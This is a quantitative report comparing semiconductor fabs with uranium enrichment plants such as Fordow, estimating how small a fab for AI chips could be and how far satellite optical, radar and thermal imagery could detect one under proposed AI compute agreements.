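| Region | Start of construction to production, 1990–2020 (days) | The same, 2010–2020 (days) | Permits and design before construction (months) | Construction (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
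| Japan | 584 | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 6 | 13 |
| Europe (with the Middle East in the day counts) | 690 | – | 10 | 24 |
| China | 701 | 675 | – | – |
| Americas (United States in the other columns) | 736 | 918 | 14 | 24 |
| South-East Asia (Singapore and Malaysia in the month counts) | 781 | – | 7 | 16 |

The sources disagree about where Exyte's count ends. Semiconductor Digest reports that it ends when wafer production starts, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes Taiwan's 19-month total as ending at handover. VerWey's data support handover as the endpoint. VerWey's figure for Taiwan is 642 days, or 21 months, which is eight months longer than Exyte's 13 months of construction. The American figure is 918 days, or 30 months, which is six months longer than Exyte's 24. Those extra six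 to eight months are a reasonable time for installing and qualifying tools.

Permits explain only part of the American delay. By Exyte's count, an American fab takes 38 months from the start of permits and design, 19 more than one in Taiwan. Eight of the extra months pass before construction and 11 during it. Exyte attributes the slower construction partly to the fact that American crews do not work around the clock. Taiwanese builders are also experienced enough to work from drawings with about half the usual detail.

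VerWey blames permit rules for part of the slowdown in the United States, where average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These figures are counted from the start of construction, so time spent getting permits before then cannot have caused the increase. Permits needed during construction may have contributed, as may labour shortages and weak demand. The 2010s average covers only 22 American fabs, so a few slow projects could also have raised it considerably.

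Capacity seems to affect build time less than location does. Among fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, those in China took an average of 655 days to build, less than the country's overall average. Those in Taiwan took an average of 731 days, more than Taiwan's overall average, but there were only four.

The first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months to build, about a year longer than the average American fab of the 2010s and almost twice as long as the world average.

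### When did Fordow begin?

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in a letter on 21 September 2009, and the American, French and British leaders revealed the site publicly four days later. According to NTI's profile, enrichment began in December 2011. These dates are fairly well established, but the date construction started is uncertain.

| Possible start | Evidence | Time to first enrichment |
|---|---|---|
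| 2002 | IAEA satellite images and captured Iranian documents | 9–10 years |
| 2004 | Public satellite images | 7–8 years |
| 2006 | American account | 5–6 years |
| Second half of 2007 | Iranian account | 4–4.5 years |

The two earliest dates may refer to tunnels that Iran dug for another purpose. CNN's Cotovio and Lendon report in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* that the public images from 2004 show two square white structures where the tunnel entrances are now. Iran says the military already had an underground site there and that work on an enrichment plant began only in 2007. If so, the images from 2002 and 2004 show a military base being built. NTI also describes the tunnels as originally belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

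Albright, Pabian and Stricker reject this explanation in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*. They rely on documents that Israel seized from an Iranian archive in 2018, which describe the site as intended from the beginning to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Iran has dismissed the Israeli disclosures, but forgery is hard to believe because Albright and Pabian found that the archive's plan matches the tunnel entrances.

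The American date of 2006 refers to the enrichment plant, as does an estimate by Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security. In 2009, long before it had the archive, the institute used satellite images to place the start of construction between June 2006 and June 2007. The earlier and later dates could both be right. Iran reorganised its weapons programme in 2003 and later gave the site to its civilian nuclear agency, so construction may have stopped for a time and resumed in 2006 or 2007.

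Iran had done much of the work by the time of the disclosure. In 2009 a large support building already stood outside, and workers were digging what was probably a ventilation shaft. When inspectors first entered in late October, they found two halls without centrifuges. One had its piping in place. In the other, workers were removing the piping and cutting away more rock to make room for larger uranium feed equipment. Two weeks later, all the piping in that hall was gone.

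Another two years passed before enrichment began. By then Iran was modifying the plant while it was under inspection, and in June 2011 it changed the plant's declared purpose from 5% to 20% enrichment. As with the second Arizona fab, the total includes time when building speed was not the main constraint.

### A North Korean hall and the tunnels near Natanz

A country that already has centrifuges and a suitable building can work much faster. In November 2010, North Korean officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. They told him that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished days before his visit, which would be about 19 months. The hall was inside a former fuel-fabrication building, so it needed no new foundations or frame. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have developed the machines in that time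 and suspected earlier work elsewhere. The 19 months therefore cover only fitting out the hall, just as the figures for fabs leave out the time suppliers need to make the tools.

Tunnelling can take much longer. Iran had begun a large underground complex near Natanz by 2021, and it was still unfinished in February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that satellite images from that month showed workers pouring concrete over one entrance and piling rock and soil above another. Smaller vehicles near the entrances suggested that Iran might be fitting out the interior.

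Iran has linked the site to a new centrifuge assembly plant, and the complex may never become an enrichment plant. The institute doubted that the one probable ventilation shaft and the power lines it could see would be enough for enrichment. The five years are a guide to how long deep tunnels can take, but part of that time was spent strengthening the site against air attack.

### Similar times, different amounts of outdoor work

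| Plant | Building time | Main outdoor work |
|---|---|---|
| Average fab, 1990–2020 | Just over 22 months | New building and site works |
| First Arizona fab | 42–44 months | New building, roads, water lines and drainage |
| Second Arizona fab | 65–70 months (planned) | New building |
| North Korean hall | About 19 months | Alterations to an existing building |
| Fordow | 4–10 years | Tunnel entrances, spoil, support building and shaft |
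| Tunnels near Natanz | More than 5 years, unfinished in February 2026 | Tunnel entrances, spoil and concrete cover |

Deliveries give an idea of how much more outdoor work a fab requires. Exyte's large fab has 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, less than the one in Arizona, and needs 785,000 cubic yards (600,000 cubic metres) of concrete. If a mixer lorry carries 8 cubic metres, that is

600,000 / 8 = 75,000 loads

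or about 200 a day for a year. The fab also needs 83,000 tons of steel to reinforce the concrete, as well as cranes to lift the separate steel frame into place.

If Fordow's tunnels and rooms cover 10,000 square metres, over three times the area of the centrifuge floor, and average 6 metres in height, Iran would have had to dig out 60,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so lorries would have had to remove 90,000 cubic metres. At 10 cubic metres per lorry, that is 9,000 loads, or about 12 a day over two years. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the fab would still need several times as many loads for its concrete alone.

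Habib's plant could go into an existing warehouse, where the builders would do almost all their work indoors.

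## How small a fab could be and still matter

The main objection to comparing TSMC's Arizona fab with Fordow is that a state that wanted AI chips only for its own use would not need a fab that large. The Arizona fab could make 100,000 large AI processors with about 1% of a year's output. But a fab built for 1% of the output would still need roughly 10 to 27% of the cleanroom space, so it would still be much larger than a small centrifuge plant.

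### Wafers per hundred thousand chips

The number of chips, or dies, that fit on a wafer is roughly

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off, and large dies lose more this way than small ones. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres that came out in 2022, has a die of 814 square millimetres. This is close to the largest area a scanner can print at once, 858 square millimetres. For a 300-millimetre wafer,

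N = 70,686/814 − 942/40.3 ≈ 63

Some of these will have defects. If 60% work, 100,000 chips need

100,000 / (63 × 0.60) ≈ 2,650 wafers

or 220 a month for a year. That is 1.1% of a fab starting 20,000 a month, and fills about nine of the pods that carry wafers around the building.

Newer processors need more silicon. Nvidia's Rubin was moving into mass production in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Rubin joins two dies of around 800 square millimetres each. A wafer holds 64 dies of that size, enough for 32 processors if they all work. The manufacturer can test the dies before joining them, so a defect in one doesn't waste the other.

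| Share of dies that work | H100: wafers a month | Share of a 20,000-wafer fab | Rubin: wafers a month | Share of a 20,000-wafer fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 165 | 0.8% | 330 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 220 | 1.1% | 430 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 440 | 2.2% | 870 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1,320 | 6.6% | 2,600 | 13% |

Rubin is less demanding than the table suggests. Each Rubin GPU does several times as many calculations a second as an H100, so a state would need fewer of them for a given amount of computing power.

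The low yields are realistic for a new fab. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = exp(−D·S)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 60% on the H100 corresponds to one defect per 16 square centimetres. A fab with five times as many defects would get 0.6⁵, or 8%. A phone processor has about an eighth of the area, so 73% of those would still work. A fab could therefore be good enough for phones and waste nearly all of its AI dies.

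Chip designers recover part of this loss. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so a die with a few bad blocks is still usable. The objection stands even at 10%, because the state would need only a small part of a commercial fab's output.

### How many chips would matter

The figure of 100,000 chips comes from a proposed limit on computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits that four proposed AI agreements would set. Some cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, and others cap the number a group of chips can do each second. The highest per-second cap is 10²⁰ operations. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so 100,000 of them would reach that cap.

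The next table converts several of these limits into wafers. For the caps on training, it assumes that a run lasts 100 days and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed, which is typical. All rows assume a 60% yield. The last column shows how long a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would take to start that many.

| Proposed limit | H100s needed | Wafers | Time to start them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations in training | 290,000 | 7,700 | 12 days |
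| 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 | 2,650 | 4 days |
| 10¹⁹ operations a second | 10,000 | 265 | 10 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations in training | 2,900 | 77 | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ operations in training | 290 | 8 | 17 minutes |
| Monitoring of any group of 16 H100s | 16 | 1 | 2 minutes |

The strictest proposal would have states monitor groups of chips so small that one wafer could supply two such groups. The number of wafers that matters therefore varies by a factor of several thousand, depending on the agreement.

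AI chips take up little of the industry's wafer capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, but over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that AI processors also need.

### Why the fab does not shrink to 1%

A fab needs every kind of tool in its process, however few wafers it makes. If one tool of kind i can handle cᵢ wafer starts a month, a fab starting w wafers a month needs

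n(w) = Σ ⌈w/cᵢ⌉

tools, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At 20,000 wafers a month, the rounding makes little difference to the kinds that the fab has in large numbers. At 220, nearly every term rounds up to one, and the total is simply the number of kinds.

Even a small fab would need a whole EUV scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus to reportedly install 10 EUV chipmaking tools at its fab* very roughly estimates that five scanners can support 17,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, or 3,400 to 4,000 each. A fab starting 220 wafers a month would use its one scanner about 6% of the time, but the machine would need the same floor, cranes and vibration control as in a busy fab.

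A fab also needs all of its supporting systems however few wafers it makes, though engineers can make much of the equipment smaller. It has to clean its air, circulate its ultrapure water and keep separate equipment for each gas, chemical and kind of waste.

Rounding up adds less than one tool for each kind, so a fab's needs are roughly a fixed part plus a part that grows with output. For the cleanroom area,

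A(w) = A₀ + a·w

where A₀ is the area of a line with one of everything and a is the extra area for each additional wafer start a month. The same form works for electricity. The first Arizona fab supplies one point on the line, with 58,000 square metres and 119 megawatts at 20,000 wafers a month. The fixed part has to come from much smaller lines.

### What pilot lines suggest

Research institutes run complete or nearly complete sets of chipmaking tools without trying to make many chips. The best known is imec in Leuven, Belgium. Imec (2026) put its cleanroom at over 12,000 square metres when it opened a 2,000-square-metre extension in February. *Imec opens NanoIC pilot line to promote sub-2 nm chip technology* (Wiley Industry News, 2026) reports plans for another 4,000 square metres. Imec has also agreed with ASML to install ASML's whole product range.

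The Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State is about the same size. CSIS's *Albany NanoTech’s Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center* gives 135,000 square feet (12,500 square metres) of cleanroom, rising to 185,000 (17,200) with a new building called NanoFab Reflection. The Center for Economic Growth's *Advanced Electronics R&D and Manufacturing* (2024) lists 300 toolsets and 140,000 square feet of cleanroom before the expansion, which works out to 43 square metres per toolset, close to the 48 per tool estimated for Arizona.

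The third case is Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter leading-edge manufacturing from scratch. The trade publication AEI reports that Rapidus had connected more than 200 tools at its fab in Hokkaido by June 2025. A month later it had a working 2-nanometre test transistor, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Strategic Industrial Cluster Plan (Hokkaido Region)*. A test transistor needs fewer steps than a finished chip, so 200 tools may be slightly too few for a full line.

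| Line | Cleanroom (m²) | Tools | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron's area at Albany | 1,500 | 80 | – |
| Imec | Over 12,000 | – | – |
| Albany before the new building | 12,500–13,000 | 300 | – |
| Rapidus in mid-2025 | – | Over 200 | Trial production only |
| First Arizona fab | 58,000 | About 1,200, if typical | 20,000–25,000 |

A line with 200 to 300 tools would need about 5,000 to 15,000 square metres of cleanroom, based on 24 square metres per tool in a standard fab and 48 in Arizona. Imec and Albany are near the top of this range, or just above it if Albany's new building is included.

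The research lines at these two institutes could be larger or smaller than a small production fab would need to be. Both institutes serve many companies at once and keep tools for several competing processes, which one manufacturer would not need. Equipment makers can also fit tools more tightly. Tokyo Electron's 80 tools at Albany, for example, take up less than 19 square metres each. But a breakdown matters less in research than in production, where a line with only one of each tool would stop, so a cautious builder would buy two of the less reliable kinds.

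Rapidus's fab is a poor guide to the minimum size of the building because the company designed it for much larger output than it will start with. The Cabinet Secretariat expects production to start at a few thousand wafers a month in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 25,000. Tom's Hardware puts the starting rate at roughly 6,000. The region is already paying for a 19.8-billion-yen water pipeline, due in 2027, to support the larger output. Starting small also didn't save much time. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and took 21 months to connect its first 200 tools, about as long as an average fab takes to reach production.

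Floor area is the best available guide to electricity demand. At Arizona's average of 2 kilowatts per square metre, a fab with a 15,000-square-metre cleanroom would draw 30 megawatts. Idle tools draw less than busy ones, so half that density is reasonable for the low end, which gives 5 megawatts for 5,000 square metres. The new Albany building is close to this smaller size, with 50,000 square feet (4,600 square metres) of cleanroom. Arcadis (2025), the engineering firm designing it, announced that the project included an upgrade to the site's high-voltage switchyard.

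With these two values for each fixed part, the formula gives the following ranges.

| Wafer starts a month | Share of output | Cleanroom (m²) | Share of cleanroom | Electricity (MW) | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1.1% | 5,600–15,500 | 10–27% | 6–31 | 5–26% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10,300–19,300 | 18–33% | 16–39 | 14–33% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 20,900–27,900 | 36–48% | 39–57 | 33–48% |
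| 20,000 | 100% | 58,000 | 100% | 119 | 100% |

The rest of the building does not shrink faster than the cleanroom. NanoFab Reflection has 310,000 square feet (28,800 square metres) of floor space, according to NY Creates' *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center*, so the cleanroom takes up 16% of it. The shares are 11% and 17% in two older buildings listed in NY Creates' *Albany NanoTech Complex*, compared with 18% at TSMC. Albany's buildings also contain offices and laboratories that a small fab could do without, but 30,000 square metres is a plausible total even for the smallest fab in the table.

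Water use would probably shrink more than floor area. Rinsing 220 wafers a month would take 90 to 130 cubic metres of city water a day. If the small fab evaporated as much water per unit of electricity as the Arizona fab does, cooling would take another 190 to 940. Scrubbers and idle tools would add an amount that is hard to estimate. The total might be a few hundred to a little over a thousand cubic metres a day, compared with 18,000 in Arizona. Most of the small fab's water would evaporate instead of going down the drain.

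### A small fab would have capacity to spare

A line with one of each tool could make far more than 220 wafers a month. The slowest kind of tool limits its output. A typical fab has 1,200 tools of perhaps 200 to 300 kinds, or four to six of each on average, but it needs many more of the slow ones. If it has 20 of the slowest kind for 20,000 wafers a month, each can handle 1,000 a month.

At that rate, a minimum line would make about 450,000 H100-sized chips a year with a 60% yield. Anyone building a fab to make only 100,000 a year would still have to buy most of the equipment needed to make four times as many. So the smallest fab that makes engineering sense is bigger than the smallest one that matters under most of the proposed limits.

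Gaseous diffusion had the same property, since even a very small plant would have needed nearly 1,800 stages to reach 90% enrichment.

### Centrifuges have almost no fixed part

A centrifuge plant can grow or shrink by one cascade at a time. An Iranian cascade of about 174 machines takes up 174 square metres at Iran's spacing and, at 200 watts a machine, draws 35 kilowatts. Two cascades need twice the space and power. A plant of any size also needs equipment to feed in the gas and collect the product, but that equipment is small enough to fit in an ordinary workshop.

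In Habib's cases, an enrichment plant can shrink from 1,000 centrifuges to 160 if it uses reactor fuel as feed. Its floor area and electrical load fall in proportion, from 500 to 80 square metres and from 200 to 32 kilowatts.

The small fab's cleanroom would be 11 to 31 times the area of Habib's larger plant, compared with 116 times for the Arizona fab's. It would use 30 to 155 times as much electricity as that plant, compared with about 600 times for the Arizona fab. The gap widens again if the enrichment plant is smaller too. Compared with the plant with 160 centrifuges, the small fab would have 70 to 190 times the floor area and use 200 to 970 times the electricity.

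### Could anyone build one in secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, judge that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to hold for the next few years, but to change if a dangerous system comes to need less computing power, because the fab could then be smaller and simpler. Better algorithms make this more likely by reducing the computing power needed.

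Their main evidence is how few companies can do each step. ASML dominates EUV scanners, TSMC dominates advanced logic chips, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that building a whole chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult". But building a whole supply chain is harder than building one fab with tools bought from others.

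Koopmanschap and Barten give no minimum size, power demand or cost for a covert fab, and no date or computing threshold at which one would become feasible. They do make such estimates for hidden data centres. Without similar numbers for fabs, it is hard to tell whether their judgement rests more on a fab's size or on its complexity.

The pilot lines suggest that complexity limits who can build a small fab more than floor space or power does. Many ordinary factories have 30,000 square metres of floor and draw 10 megawatts, but far fewer organisations can obtain several hundred kinds of specialised tool and get them to work together. Rapidus builds openly, buys from the usual suppliers and developed its process at IBM's laboratory in Albany. The Japanese government has given it about 2.4 trillion yen in research support since 2022. It still expects to take more than four years to get from breaking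 ground to volume production, and it had about 1,500 employees in December 2025, two years before volume production was due to start.

The fixed set of tools also complicates the forecast that a lower threshold would make covert fabs feasible. A fab needs one of each tool whether it makes 100,000 chips or 1,000, so cutting the number would hardly shrink it. A lower threshold helps a covert builder mainly by making older chips good enough. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process without EUV, does about a third as many operations a second as an H100. Matching 100,000 H100s with A100s would take some 700 wafers a month, which a small line could still make. That line would not need an EUV scanner, but it would need most of the other kinds of tool.

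Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this would not be the first weak point in an agreement, because a covert fab would remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. The estimates in this report support that argument for small numbers of chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would occupy about 2,000 square metres and draw about 10 megawatts, while one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In both cases, the smallest fab would need at least 5,600 square metres of cleanroom.

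With 100,000 chips, however, the data centre would draw about 100 megawatts, at least three times as much as a small fab that could make all those chips in a year.

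## What satellites can see

Any modern imaging satellite can pick out a building the size of the first Arizona fab, but it is harder to tell from the image whether it is a fab or some other large factory. Nuclear analysts have long had this problem with enrichment plants. Satellites photographed both Fordow and a North Korean plant at Kangson years before the public learned what they were.

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, and radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes. The table gives typical figures for late 2026. Its last two columns treat the Arizona cleanroom as a square 240 metres on a side and Habib's centrifuge hall as a square 22 metres on a side.

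| Satellite | Pixel size | Time between images of one site | Pixels across the fab | Pixels across the centrifuge hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free optical | 10 m | About 5 days | 24 | 2 |
| Planet's main fleet, optical | 3–4 m | About 1 day | 60–80 | 6–7 |
| Sharpest commercial optical | 25–50 cm | Hours to days, to order | 480–960 | 44–88 |
| Landsat, free thermal | 100 m | 8 days | 2–3 | Less than 1 |
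| HotSat-2, commercial thermal | About 3.5 m | Several days | 69 | 6 |
| Sentinel-1, free radar | About 20 m | 6–12 days | 12 | 1 |
| Sharpest commercial radar | 25–50 cm | Hours to days, to order | 480–960 | 44–88 |

### Optical images

Korda, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, writes in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that the best commercial images have a resolution of 25 centimetres per pixel or better, compared with about a metre sixteen years earlier. Korda also writes that larger fleets can image the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres, which is probably an overstatement. Planet's main fleet covers nearly all land about once a day, but with pixels of 3 to 4 metres. Sharper satellites mostly photograph places that customers request, so sharp images are scarcest for places nobody yet suspects.

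Coarse satellite images can show the early stages of construction. Clearing and excavation turn tens of hectares into bare soil, which is easy to see in 10-metre pixels. The concrete and steel frame then takes four to six months to build. A satellite that passes every five days can photograph it 24 to 36 times in that period, and would still get 8 to 12 clear images if cloud spoiled two-thirds of them.

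While a fab is being built, the perforated concrete floor beneath its cleanroom may lie open to the sky until the roof goes on. The holes are typically about half a metre wide, or two pixels in the sharpest satellite images, so a regular grid of them might just be visible. Seeing the grid would help identify a fab because few other buildings have such a floor, but the floor may be exposed for only weeks.

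Analysts have to recognise a finished fab from its outside, and most of the useful details show up only in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less. Exhaust stacks on the roof are a metre or two wide. Cooling towers have round fans several metres across, and a substation has rows of transformers with power lines leading in. Gas plants have storage tanks and tall air-separation columns that cast long shadows. Analysts can work out the height of the main building from its shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 21-metre fab casts a 21-metre shadow, or 70 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel.

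Traffic is of limited use as a clue. NIST estimated 25 lorries a day for the Arizona site in 2024. If each stayed for two hours, an image taken at a random moment would show about two of them. The car parks, with some 4,000 shaded spaces, are a better guide to how many people work there, but large car plants and warehouses also have big car parks.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a small antenna collects as the satellite moves along its path, producing fine detail that would otherwise require a very long antenna. It works at night and through cloud. Metal corners reflect the pulses strongly, so steel frames, pipe racks and pylons stand out.

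Radar can also detect changes too small to see. The satellite returns to the same point in its orbit, and software compares the two sets of echoes wave by wave. In Korda's example, the optical image shows only that a road into a nuclear facility exists, but the radar comparison shows that something disturbed the road's surface between the two passes, possibly construction or heavy vehicles.

On unpaved ground, the truck traffic from the 200 loads of concrete a day that a large fab needs would be obvious in radar images. The dozen loads of rock a day estimated for Fordow might be obvious too, because dry ground otherwise changes little between images. Elsewhere, rain and growing plants also change the ground, which makes the images harder to compare. Once the fab is running and its roads are paved, radar adds little to an optical image.

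### How warm a roof looks from above

Thermal imaging seems like the natural way to find a building that uses as much electricity as a town. The free thermal images from Landsat satellites have 100-metre pixels. The British company SatVu sells much sharper images from HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. HotSat-2's predecessor failed after about six months in orbit.

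A surface that receives extra heat warms up until it loses that heat as fast as it arrives. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small temperature rise ΔT adds 4εσT³ΔT watts per square metre. Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Moving air carries away another hΔT. If q is the heat released per square metre, then

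ΔT ≈ q / (4εσT³ + h)

At 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius) and an emissivity of 0.95, the radiation term is about 6 watts per square metre per degree. In a light wind the convection term, h, is about 10, so each extra 16 watts per square metre warms the surface by one degree.

If all 200 kilowatts from Habib's plant left through its 500-square-metre roof, the heat flow would be 400 watts per square metre, making the roof 25 degrees warmer than an unheated one. A camera with 3.5-metre pixels would cover the roof with about 41 pixels and would almost certainly detect the difference. In a 100-metre pixel, the roof would fill only 5% of the area, so the average temperature would rise by 1.3 degrees.

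The Arizona fab's heat leaves by routes other than the roof. If the 200 megawatts usually quoted for the fab were spread over its 58,000-square-metre roof, the heat would come to 3,400 watts per square metre, and the same calculation would make the roof more than 200 degrees hotter than its surroundings. The formula is accurate only for small temperature rises, but no real roof gets anywhere near that hot.

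An insulated roof lets through about 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. When the fab is at 22 degrees and the outside air is at 2 degrees, the roof loses 6 watts per square metre, enough to warm its outer surface by 0.4 degrees. Only about 350 kilowatts of the 200 megawatts escape through the roof.

Most of the heat leaves the cooling towers by evaporation, so the towers never get very hot. On a cold night, their outlets might be 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings. Towers that remove about 200 megawatts of heat need some 14 fans, each 5.5 metres across, with a combined opening of 333 square metres. That is 3% of the area of a 100-metre pixel, so the outlets would raise the pixel's average temperature by 0.7 degrees. On a hot, dry afternoon in Phoenix, the outlets can be cooler than the air around them.

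| Heat source | Rise in a 100-metre pixel (°C) | Rise in a 3.5-metre pixel (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kW, all through a 500 m² roof | 1.3 | 25 |
| 200 kW, one-tenth through the roof | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 200 MW, all through the fab roof (not realistic) | Over 200 | Over 200 |
| 200 MW, through an insulated fab roof in cold weather | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 200 MW, at the cooling-tower outlets on a cold night | 0.7 | 20 |

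In a thermal image with 100-metre pixels, a fab can look cooler than a centrifuge hall that uses a thousandth of the power but has a thin roof. Sharper thermal images show the fab's cooling towers clearly, but an optical image would show them too.

Ordinary roofs also vary in apparent temperature by more than most of the values in the table. A dark roof in the midday sun can be 20 or 30 degrees hotter than a white one, so night images are more useful. Even at night, a roof with an emissivity of 0.90 can look a few degrees colder than one at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.95. Comparing images of the same building before and after it starts up avoids much of this problem.

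Deep tunnels remove the roof from the question. The halls at Fordow lie 80 to 90 metres underground, according to Cotovio and Lendon, in *Here’s what we know about Iran’s Fordow nuclear site*. The time that heat takes to spread through rock is roughly the square of the depth divided by the rock's thermal diffusivity, about a millionth of a square metre a second:

t ≈ 80² / 10⁻⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁹ seconds

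or about 200 years. Only the air and water leaving the tunnels could give the plant away.

### Detecting heat is not identifying a fab

Thermal images are good at showing whether a known facility is operating. SatNow's *SatVu Releases First Light Imagery from HotSat-2 Satellite* (2026) reports that the satellite recorded heat at a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced that it was refining domestic crude again. The site was already known to be a refinery, so the image did not have to identify it. SatVu (2026) likewise describes the satellite's task as measuring what is operating and what is idle.

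Thermal satellite images could help inspectors check on a fab that a state had declared closed. But an unknown building with warm cooling towers could be a data centre, a cold store or a chemical plant. Steady heat through nights and weekends would rule out many factories, but not data centres, which also run around the clock.

### Estimating power by counting fans

Epoch AI estimates the power of data centres from optical images of their cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The power of the computing equipment is then

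P = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implies almost exactly the same capacity.

Product data suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

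Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method covers the energy calculations but not how to analyse the images, the step where the Wisconsin mistake occurred.

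Much of the method should work for a fab. The Omaha towers handle 15 megawatts per fan. With fans of that size, the 11 cooling towers on one building at TSMC's Arizona site could handle 165 megawatts if each has one fan, or 330 if each has two. The first fab gives off about 136 megawatts of heat. Some of the towers may be spares or meant for the second fab, so the estimate gives only the right order of magnitude.

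The next step, estimating output from power, works much less well. Epoch can estimate how many chips a data centre contains by dividing its power by the known power of each chip, but a fab's electricity use per wafer depends on its process and how busy it is. An estimate of the Arizona fab's 119 megawatts that is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could be anywhere from 85 to 167 megawatts. With a fixed load of 5 to 30 megawatts, the earlier formula converts that range to 12,000 to 31,000 wafers a month. This assumes that the analyst knows the process, which matters because some older processes use half as much electricity per wafer. An analyst also can't tell from the number of fans on the roof whether a fab has few orders.

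Epoch usually finds data centres by following leads from company announcements, news reports and databases rather than by searching blindly. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked there for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Even with such leads, Epoch estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. It is also more likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts, and a minimum-size fab would draw only 6 to 31 megawatts.

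Epoch tells data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A fab has all of these, so to tell it from a data centre, an analyst would have to look for features a data centre lacks, such as gas plants, chemical exhaust stacks and a large wastewater works.

### Three chip plants in Shenzhen

In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three semiconductor plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes images from 2022 and April 2025 of a huge complex under construction since 2022. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the images also showed that the plants were built quickly and in the same "distinctive style".

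The images did not show who was behind the plants. The newspaper learned of Huawei's role from people familiar with the project and from visits near the sites. The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that two of the three plants belong on paper to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis says only that it believes Huawei owns and runs the fabs in this network.

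From the images alone, an analyst could have measured the buildings, dated their construction and guessed that they had a common designer. But the three similar-looking plants belong to companies in different businesses. Only one was reportedly Huawei's own line for advanced chips, and the images would not have shown which one. Rumours that Huawei was involved in five chip plants had been circulating since 2023, so the images were not the first lead.

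### Natanz and Fordow

Two secret Iranian enrichment plants became public through information from people or intelligence agencies. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002 and described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel, which told analysts where to look. Satellite images from later that year showed very large underground halls that Iran had not yet covered, and these helped analysts work out that the site was for centrifuges.

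Fordow was harder to recognise. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, compared images from June 2004 and March 2005 and found little progress at the tunnels. Iran's military had many similar tunnels. There was far more digging by January 2009, but it still did not show what the tunnels were for.

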